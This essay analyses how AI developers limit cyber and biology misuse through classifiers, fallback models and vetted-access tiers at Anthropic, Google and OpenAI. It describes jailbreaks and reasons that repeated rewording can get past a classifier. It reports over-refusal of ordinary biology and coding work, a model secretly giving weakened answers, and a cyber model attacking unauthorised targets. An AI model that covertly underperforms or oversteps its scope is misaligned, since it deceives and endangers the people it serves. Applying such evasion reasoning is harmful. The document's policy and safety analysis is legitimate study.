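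The case of China and Russia is harder. Chinese companies make routers and cameras used around the world, and criminals take over large numbers of them to launch further attacks. Flaws in a Tenda router can therefore harm people far from China. If Anthropic's only aim were to repair the most dangerous software, it would have good reason to help Tenda.

But Chinese rules require companies to tell the government about flaws in their products within two days. A company there could also use the model to search for flaws in American software, and Anthropic would have little power to stop the government from learning the results. At a conference in Singapore in April, a member of a Chinese think tank reportedly asked Anthropic for access to the model, and Anthropic refused. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied that the request had anything to do with its government.

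The United States government also has both defensive and offensive interests. Axios reported in April that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, although its parent organisation, the Pentagon, had blacklisted Anthropic. The agency protects American networks and spies on foreign ones. Officials in Beijing could reasonably doubt that every organisation with access had only defensive aims.

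Mosk compares Glasswing's exclusions to export controls, except that a private company decides who is eligible. The comparison is apt, but the exclusions gave the partners a lead of only months before GLM-5.3 provided Chinese firms with a domestic model of similar skill. A longer lead would have done more to slow Chinese attackers, but it would also have left flaws in Chinese products unfixed for longer.

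### Google's 13-day restriction

Google set up a similar programme, Fairwind, in September 2026. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* introduced it as a way to give trusted customers, government agencies and security partners access to advanced Gemini models. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that the programme is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and organisations that maintain widely used software, and offered them a cybersecurity version of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

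Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives the conditions for access in more detail than the public accounts of Glasswing. Organisations must apply, and Google checks their security history and record of ethical conduct. Only an organisation's own security teams may use the cyber model. The organisation must give each user a separate login with strong authentication and monitor what they do, and it may not share or resell access. Staff may use the model for tasks that could also serve an attacker, such as taking apart malicious software or running authorised attack simulations, but only for defence or academic research.

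These rules address some of the ways a partner could leak access. A thief with an employee's stolen password, for example, would still have to get past a second login check. An application process also lets organisations that Google hasn't thought of ask for access, though a small clinic may have trouble proving its security record.

On 30 September, Google announced a more powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, and at first limited it to vetted cybersecurity experts. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief AI architect, wrote, "Safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Google also volunteered to give the US government early access. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reports that the company planned to extend access to AI Ultra subscribers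 once it considered the model robust enough.

The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

Defenders can't repair much in thirteen days, which is less than the median time a finished Firefox fix has taken to reach users. Google's phased release makes more sense as a final test of the model and its safeguards, in which friendly experts could look for problems before everyone else.

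A longer delay would also have achieved less than Anthropic's did in April. By the end of September, people could use Fable 5 with safeguards, or download GLM-5.3 and remove its safeguards. Releasing Argon therefore added less risk, provided it was not much better at hacking than the models attackers could already get.

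## Blocking dangerous requests in a public model

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Mythos 5 was available only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. The versions differ in their classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for requests in restricted categories and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic runs all of the classifiers on Fable 5 and turns some of them off on Mythos 5.

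A company that leaves dangerous material out of training has to decide in advance what the model should not know. A company that uses classifiers instead can tighten or loosen the restrictions after release and apply them to some users but not others. But the model still has the dangerous ability, and a user who gets past the classifier can use it.

### What happens to a request

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 why a login page rejects valid passwords. A classifier treats the request as ordinary debugging, so Fable 5 answers. The programmer then asks for a program that breaks into the page. The classifier flags this request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it, and a message tells the programmer about the switch. Classifiers also check what the model writes, so a request that looks innocent can still trigger a classifier if the answer becomes dangerous.

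At launch, the restricted categories were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Rivals could use distillation to copy the model's abilities and release them without safeguards. Anthropic reported that fallback occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News notes that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption and doesn't measure false alarms.

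The figure also counts sessions, not requests. If a session contains 20 requests and the classifiers flag one request in 400, about 5% of sessions will include a fallback. The average also hides differences between users, since a biologist at launch would have seen the message constantly and a novelist might never see it.

Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal that names the classifier responsible. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, they have to set up the fallback themselves.

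Fallback is less annoying than a refusal, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. It also adds little risk, since Opus 4.8 was already public and an attacker could have asked it directly. But the fallback model needs good safeguards of its own. The software blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of a later version ran on the fallback model.

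One restriction was at first hidden from users. When they asked for help building advanced AI, such as designing the systems that train it, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called this "shockingly hostile". Within two days, Anthropic apologised and promised a visible fallback for these requests too.

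According to the company's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. That may be true, but a researcher who doesn't know that an answer is worse than usual may rely on it. A visible fallback at least lets the user look for help elsewhere.

### Where the line falls in cybersecurity

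Anthropic tries to block only some requests related to computer security. In July, it published the four classes of request that its cyber classifiers are meant to tell apart.

| Class | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding malicious software from antivirus programs | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a client's defences by attacking them, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
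| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, investigating an attack | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row a safety margin. The classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request has to look very safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

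The line between the second and third classes depends on marginal risk. If other widely available models can find a flaw, letting Fable 5 find it gives attackers little new ability and helps defenders repair it. The line should therefore move as other models improve. It is hard to apply because a classifier may have to judge how difficult a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

### Getting past the classifiers

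Determined users sometimes get past filters like these with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour, which may not be dangerous. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

Fable 5 did well in tests before its release. One outside partner sent it single requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. Outsiders who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. If 10,000 people each tried for an hour after the release, they would spend about ten times as many hours as the outsiders who were offered rewards.

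Amazon researchers soon found a narrower jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Their report led to a government order that took the model offline until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a stricter classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic's account is right, the classifier now interrupts honest programmers more often to block a kind of help that attackers could easily get elsewhere.

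With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. For example, a jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, if no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

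Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can find and fix the major ones before criminals use them. This aim is realistic for hacking, where most attacks do limited damage. It is less reassuring for biology, where a single successful attack could be catastrophic, which helps explain why Anthropic restricted biology so broadly.

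### When malicious requests are rare

A classifier can mistakenly flag a harmless request, which is a false alarm, or let a harmful one through, which is a miss. When attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier flags mostly harmless requests.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send a million biology requests, 10 of them malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag about 20,000 harmless requests and, on average, 9.5 malicious ones. Only about one in 2,100 flagged requests would be malicious, even though the classifier is right about 98% of the time.

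A flag is therefore very weak evidence against any user. If each request came from a different person and the company closed every flagged account, it would shut out about 2,100 honest users for each attacker. Passing the request to a weaker model is much more proportionate.

The table shows what happens if the developer cuts false alarms by 85%, both when the classifier catches as many malicious requests as before and when its catch rate falls to 80%.

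| | Original classifier | 85% fewer false alarms, catch rate still 95% | 85% fewer false alarms, catch rate down to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests flagged | 20,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Malicious requests caught | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Malicious requests missed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Malicious share of flagged requests | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 320 | 1 in 380 |

Honest users would be equally pleased with either new classifier, but one misses four times as many malicious requests as the other. Nobody could tell them apart by counting fallbacks, because the totals differ by only one or two requests in about 3,000. To measure misses, the developer has to test the classifier on known malicious requests, disguised as well as a real attacker would disguise them.

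### How the biology restrictions changed

Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 at first passed almost every biology question to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it made the change because it worried that well-funded groups would seek help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work.

In one test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. Anthropic's Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for this task. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The result suggests that leaving viral data out of specialised biological models will achieve less if general models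 can do similar work.

Biologists soon complained. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote on X that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. His post is only an anecdote, but it fits the account of Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, who called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

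Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the decision by arguing that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. This is a good argument, because biologists could still use Opus 4.8, as they had before the launch, while people in other fields got the better model sooner.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. Its staff had rewritten the rules for which requests to flag, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms or laboratory results, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional researchers still could not use Fable 5 for drug development.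 Anthropic has since begun a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for them.

If fallbacks fell by 85% while the classifier kept flagging professional research, such research made up at most about 15% of the original fallbacks. Most people affected at launch were probably asking about their health or their homework. But Anthropic's later *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the 85% only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, in which case the fall in all biology fallbacks could have been smaller.

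Neither version gives the number of misses. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "generally" still trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate. Publishing it might help attackers a little, but the company could share it with government testers.

### Finding flaws but not exploiting them

The cyber classifiers were also broad. Penn told Axios at launch that some legitimate security work could go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety margin can block even benign tasks such as secure coding.

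The restrictions also worsened results on ordinary programming tasks. paddo writes that when Fable 5 came back online in July, many users thought it had become less intelligent. An outside testing firm found that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 itself had not changed.

Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, relaxed the rules to let anyone use it to find flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program. It still passes requests to a weaker model when users ask it to produce exploits, test a network by attacking it, or search for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually sell software.

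Allowing the model to look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs is a rough way to favour defenders, because a company that makes commercial software has the source code and an outsider usually doesn't. The rule fails for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. An attacker could also use Fable 5.1 to find a flaw and then write the exploit with an open-weight model. The rule makes most sense if finding flaws helps defenders more than attackers, as Anthropic believes, and if somebody then fixes the flaws.

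Anthropic expected the new cyber safeguards to interrupt programmers about 60% less often per session. Part of this reduction came from no longer blocking requests to find flaws. The classifiers may also have become more accurate, but the figure does not show by how much. Anthropic also says that it gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and that Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

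Anthropic also published results showing how much the safeguards reduce the public model's performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, the public Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity, as paddo notes. The safeguards kept the public version from completing about one in twelve of the tasks that the restricted version could do, a substantial loss for people who pose no threat.

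Version 5.2, which followed on 9 November, still sends flagged cybersecurity requests in most applications to Opus 4.8, and biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a stronger, cheaper model and wider access to Mythos for approved organisations, so the main changes were not to the classifiers.

Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific computing, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to the safeguards. The gap is much smaller than the one on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the tests are different, so this does not show that the classifiers improved.

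The classifiers now have to contain a more capable model. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on one cybersecurity benchmark, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without its safeguards, which may be why cybersecurity requests still go to the much older Opus 4.8. If flagged requests went to Anthropic's newest Opus model instead, users might get more help with hacking than the restricted model offered in September.

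The increase in biology was smaller. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model has not reached the company's next biological threshold, but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would show that it had. In one exercise involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model.

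### Why intent is hard to read

More training can stop a classifier from flagging the word "cancer", but some requests are dangerous or useful depending only on who sends them. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Others developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with either project could look much like one from someone who intends harm.

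If a vaccine researcher and a terrorist send the same words, a classifier that reads only those words must either block the researcher or let the terrorist through. Users can explain their purpose, but they can also lie about it. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The same problem arises in cybersecurity, where a professional who tests a bank's defences does many of the same things as a criminal hacker, but with the bank's permission.

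A developer can avoid part of this problem by limiting what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* proposes giving people only specific outputs, such as a fix for a flaw or a security alert, so that they cannot steer the model towards an attack. The company's Claude Security product works roughly this way, using a Mythos model to scan a customer's code and suggest fixes for a person to review.

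This approach suits jobs with a predictable result. It is less safe when the customer does not own the code, because a repair can reveal the flaw to someone who wants to exploit it. It would also be hard to apply in biology, where a researcher may need open-ended advice on an experiment and there is no obvious equivalent of a patch.

### Monitoring, data retention and privacy

A classifier may miss an attack that someone spreads over many harmless-looking requests. To catch these attacks, the developer has to keep records and look for patterns.

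In the earlier example, the classifier catches 95% of malicious requests. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tries 14 wordings of a request has about an even chance that at least one gets through. But the failed attempts are flagged, and an account with a dozen flags in an afternoon is easy to notice. A virologist's account might look the same after a normal day's work, so a person has to review the flagged requests. At five minutes each, reviewing 20,000 requests would take about 1,700 hours, while reviewing 3,000 would take 250. Reducing false alarms therefore makes monitoring easier, and it also annoys fewer people.

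When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all requests to its Mythos-class models and their answers for 30 days, even when customers use the models through another company's cloud service. Anthropic says the records help it detect new jailbreaks, detect attacks spread over many requests, and reduce false alarms. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

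Data retention is a problem for customers with secrets to protect. A law firm may have promised its clients that no supplier will keep their documents, and a hospital may have similar rules for patient records. Anthropic had let some business customers use its other models without having their data stored, but it did not offer this option for Fable 5 at launch. Those customers had to accept the new terms or use a weaker model. Stored data can also leak, and governments may demand to see it.

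Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* connects the 30-day period with the US executive order on frontier models, and suggests that safety monitoring and government visibility are now closely linked. The matching number is weak evidence for this, because the order's 30 days are a period in which officials may test a model before its release, and don't concern customers' conversations. But a business worried about government access has good reason to ask who can obtain its records.

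With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the data on cloud systems it controls, Anthropic's automated monitoring checks the data there, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. A bank could then keep its records from Anthropic and still catch an employee who misuses the model. The arrangement is less reassuring if the customer itself is malicious, because its staff would be reviewing their own misuse, although the automated checks would still run.

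Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until it is available, eligible customers may use even Fable 5.2 without any data retention. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but Anthropic has temporarily given up the ability to review several weeks of these customers' past requests.

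## Checking who the user is

A classifier can't distinguish a bank's hired tester from a criminal who sends the same words, but the developer can learn more by checking who the user is. Trusted access means giving verified users capabilities that the developer blocks for the general public.

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company acknowledged that restrictions meant to stop attackers had been getting in the way of honest security work, and offered to relax them for people who proved who they were.

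### From application to withdrawal

Suppose a hospital hires a small security firm to attack its network and report the weaknesses. An employee of the firm wants a model's help, but the public version keeps refusing.

The firm starts by applying. OpenAI may ask the firm about its security expertise, the work it plans to do and the account it will use. The answers are only the firm's own claims, but under the contract that comes with OpenAI's application form for businesses, false information is a material breach, and the customer must report any changes.

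The next step, proof of identity, includes a government ID check for individuals by an outside company, Persona, and signals such as the condition of the user's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The check ties the account to a real person, which deters criminals who need to stay anonymous, but it doesn't show that the person is honest. Someone planning a first crime can have a genuine passport and a clean record.

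Businesses also have to show that the applicant is authorised to act for them. An administrator must approve and submit the application, so one employee can't enrol the company without its knowledge. A front company with convincing documents might still pass these checks.

Legitimate purpose is the hardest thing to prove. The hospital's signed contract would be strong evidence, but only for that job, and the firm may have another client next month. OpenAI makes its customers promise to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, but the model usually cannot check whether they keep that promise.

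The developer then gives the firm a tier of permissions, which limits the damage if the approval was a mistake. Someone who only studies malicious software, for example, doesn't need a model that attacks live websites.

Monitoring can catch misuse that the application didn't reveal. If the firm's account started probing forty hospitals, OpenAI would have good reason to ask questions. But OpenAI can see only what happens in the account, so once the employee has copied an exploit to another computer, it can't tell where the exploit goes.

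The last step is to withdraw access. OpenAI's contract lets it suspend a customer at its sole discretion and without a refund. Suspension ends the model's help, but any exploit the customer has already obtained will still work.

### What approval unlocks

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that trusted access would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security tasks and to help analyse compiled software without the source code. Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers got it first. OpenAI also gave it to CAISI and AISI, the American and British government testers, to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

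OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the tiers differed in May. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in widely used web software. The standard GPT-5.5 refuses or offers something safer, such as a program that checks whether a system has the flaw. For a verified user, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. If that user then asks it to attack a named website, it refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack.

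OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. The web address in the example doesn't show whether the user has permission to attack the site, so almost all of the protection comes from the earlier decision to give that user access to the model.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards around a general model for defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders had been facing high refusal rates at several AI companies.

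OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining extra privileges on a computer:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

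On this test, a user who got into Daybreak Blue gained almost nothing. Blue had removed the outer safeguards, but the model itself still refused. The requests were deliberately difficult, so Blue may help much more with ordinary defensive work. The 95% also measures how helpful the top model is to whoever controls the account, including a thief.

In one of OpenAI's examples, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a request for a Mac program that gets round the system's password prompts and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. Cookies can keep a person logged in to websites, so a thief could use the program to take over accounts. A professional tester might use it to show a client what a thief could take.

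The newest model in the series, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. OpenAI puts it in the highest risk category for cybersecurity, "Critical", whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber was "High". Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* that the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. A select group of Daybreak Red customers got it first, and by default their requests must come from approved networks, which makes a stolen password alone less useful than it would be on an ordinary account.

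Even an honest customer could have trouble if the model exceeded its instructions. The security firm might ask it to test the hospital's server and find that it had also broken into a supplier's computer. OpenAI tested for this by surrounding a difficult task with easy targets that the model had no permission to attack. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked them in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. When OpenAI added the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never attacked the forbidden targets. Even at GPT-6 Cyber's lower rate, a company running thousands of tests a day would want to include the instructions.

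### Objective criteria or chosen partners

OpenAI originally presented trusted access as an alternative to hand-picking users. In April, it said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria and more automatic checks, so that large and small defenders could qualify on the same terms. Anthropic had just done the opposite with Project Glasswing, choosing the partners itself.

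The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. On 6 October, Anthropic combined Glasswing with its existing Cyber Verification Program, which had vetted security professionals, and opened three tiers to applications. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says every tier includes its most capable models, among them Mythos 5.1. The tiers differ in what customers may do with these models. Blanco's *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (2026) lists the tiers as Defense, Red Team and Specialized, and Korean reporter 정's *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (2026) explains who can use them.

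OpenAI has become more selective as its models have improved. In August, it said both Daybreak tiers were open to approved individuals and organisations. Its current rules don't allow individuals to apply for Red. OpenAI makes some exceptions, but nobody can apply for one.

| Tier | Who can get it | What it allows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models, including GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI |
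| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on the strongest general models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red customers with a separate approval | The newest cybersecurity model | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Defense | Public bodies, companies and universities | Running security operations and analysing flaws | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Security teams that simulate attacks | Attack tests, except work that could cause large-scale harm | Anthropic |
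| Anthropic, Specialized | A few organisations | Testing the protections of power grids, air traffic, telecoms, bank transfers and government networks | Anthropic, with the US government for new applicants |

Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into the Specialized tier without requiring another application. New applicants have to pass a check that the original partners never took in the same form. This arrangement is convenient for existing customers but hard to defend as an objective rule.

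OpenAI's criteria aren't fully objective either. They include identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Microsoft would score well on the last of these, because fixing a flaw in its software can protect hundreds of millions of people, while a dentist's part-time IT technician would score badly through no fault of their own. This may be a sensible way to allocate a dangerous tool, but it means OpenAI decides who can use it to defend themselves.

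Individual defenders are also worse off with each new model. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has Red. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals on the earlier GPT-6 Astra for Blue users. If individuals are always the last to get reduced refusals on stronger models, a verified freelancer may find a newer open-weight model more helpful.

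Both companies make monitoring a condition of access. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) says that in Anthropic's programme, security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without the usual filters. OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might not be available to customers whose data it doesn't keep. Daybreak approval does not exempt customers from data retention, and those that have an exemption must set up a system called Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

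Monitoring gets harder when the customer is a middleman. OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak members from passing access on to their clients, but it lets companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build the models into security products and services. A hospital can then benefit without applying for access itself. OpenAI acknowledged in April that it may know less about who is using its models and why when people reach them through another company's platform, so it has to trust the middleman to notice abuse.

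### Trusted access in biology

OpenAI has applied the same idea to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The program is for professional researchers whose questions about virology or molecular design go to a weaker model when they use the public version of Fable.

Developers can learn more from a user's affiliation in biology than in cybersecurity. A talented hacker may work alone, but most people who study dangerous viruses need a laboratory, and the university or company that runs it usually knows what they are working on. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) bases its proposal on this. It argues that filtering content is ill-suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do, and a dangerous design may not resemble anything on a list of known threats.

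The scheme borrows from the "know your customer" rules that banks use against money laundering, and has three tiers:

1. Research institutions vouch for their own scientists and take responsibility for vetting them.
2. Software compares what the model produces with known dangerous sequences and their functions.
3. The developer watches for behaviour that doesn't match the research a user has declared.

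These layers of protection apply together, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's tiers give different customers different permissions. The second layer is still a content filter, with the weakness the paper describes. It can catch a careless attempt to copy a known toxin, but the other two layers have to deal with anything new. If a scientist who studies plant diseases suddenly asked for changes to a protein from a human respiratory virus, a reviewer could ask why, even if no software could tell whether the design would work.

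The scheme relies heavily on universities vetting their researchers carefully. A university knows its staff far better than an AI company does, but it also wants them to have the best tools, and it may sign a form for 3,000 researchers without looking closely at any of them. It would take vetting more seriously if the whole institution could lose access after one serious abuse, but that would also punish many people who had done nothing wrong.

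NTI's January 2026 framework for managed access to biological AI tools starts with the tool rather than the scientist, and restricts access more tightly for riskier tools. A program that counts cells in microscope images could stay open to everyone, while one that redesigns the outer shell of a virus might require proof of identity and a stated purpose. Under this approach, most biologists face no checks. It is harder to apply to a general model, which can do the work of many tools. The developer would have to grade individual abilities and regrade them as the model improved.

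The two proposals fit together fairly well. NTI's grading can settle when to check users, and institutional vouching offers a way to do it.

*Asymmetry by Design*, the 2025 paper in which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy set out "differential access", also considers how hard a developer should try to bring defenders in. OpenAI uses all three of the paper's approaches. It promotes access by subsidizing some defenders, manages it by making people apply for Daybreak Blue, and denies GPT-6 Cyber by default to everyone it hasn't separately approved. The paper is about cybersecurity, but the same approaches work for biology. A developer could promote access to a tool for designing vaccines against existing flu strains, and deny access by default to one that predicts which mutations would help the virus spread.

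### Dishonest users and stolen accounts

A verified user can still do harm. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. He would have passed almost any check of identity, employer and professional purpose.

As a made-up example, suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme and 10 of them are malicious. If the checks reject 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones, one attacker and about 9,490 honest users get in, and about 500 honest people are wrongly rejected. The malicious share falls from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 members. However, criminals can also take over honest members' accounts, and this risk grows with every approval.

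If thieves take over one in 1,000 accounts each year, they will get nine or ten. The programme then has about as many attackers as if it had admitted all ten malicious applicants and had no accounts stolen. Better identity checks can't prevent this, because the stolen accounts belong to people who deserved to pass.

Stronger logins can make accounts harder to steal. OpenAI requires individual members to register a hardware security key, a small physical device that holds a secret the user can't copy or email. A thief who tricks a member into revealing a password still can't log in without the key. In the example, keys that stopped 90% of takeovers would leave about one stolen account a year. Organisations can instead declare that their own login systems resist phishing, which is easier for large companies but leaves OpenAI relying on their word.

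A hardware key won't stop a member who lends out an account or sells what the model produces. The contract forbids both, and it makes the customer cover OpenAI's costs, without limit, if a third party sues over a breach. That liability should deter an established security firm much more than a criminal with a shell company and no assets.

The reply to this objection is that trusted access only has to make misuse rarer, though that is less reassuring for pathogens, where one attacker may be enough. A developer has good reason to approve a virologist for particular kinds of work, but a university email address hardly justifies lifting every biological safeguard.

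### The people left out

O'Shei (2026) complains in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access protects companies that can afford compliance contracts but not the open-source projects those companies depend on. The maintainers of those projects receive reports from everyone else's vulnerability discovery tools but don't have the best tools themselves.

OpenAI says that buying its products does not guarantee access to Daybreak. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure to apply for subsidised access, but does not promise money or a timetable. According to Riley, OpenAI is creating a separate group for infrastructure defenders within Daybreak Red and giving some individual researchers early access to Astra.

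Applicants face barriers besides money. An individual needs a paid plan, a suitable hardware key and a second secure way to log in. OpenAI won't approve anyone whose account is in a region where Daybreak isn't available. A 17-year-old who finds flaws for bug bounties is too young. A maintainer who works alone can apply for Blue but not for Red, which requires applying through a company.

Scientists face similar barriers. To register for Anthropic's team plan for scientists, which will start with 10,000 seats, a person must be a principal investigator or the equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution. The plan is a subscription and does not exempt users from the safeguards, but its rule shows how a developer can exclude some scientists by using job titles to decide who counts as one. A doctoral student can ask a supervisor to register, but a retired virologist or the founder of a two-person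 company has nobody to ask.

Developers could let professional bodies, or several established researchers, vouch for people without an employer. This would be slower and easier to abuse than checking a university's staff list. It seems worth the trouble in cybersecurity, where independent researchers find many security flaws and one bad approval rarely leads to a catastrophe. The case is weaker for the most dangerous biological work, since people without an institution usually lack a suitable laboratory and could join an institution that has one.

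### Privacy and the power to decide

Identity checks require people to hand over information that criminals want. Anthropic, which also uses Persona, asks for a physical government ID and may ask for a photo taken on the spot. It says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is. That policy limits how Anthropic uses the data but can't rule out a breach at either company. The first outsiders to get into Mythos Preview used information from a breach at a supplier.

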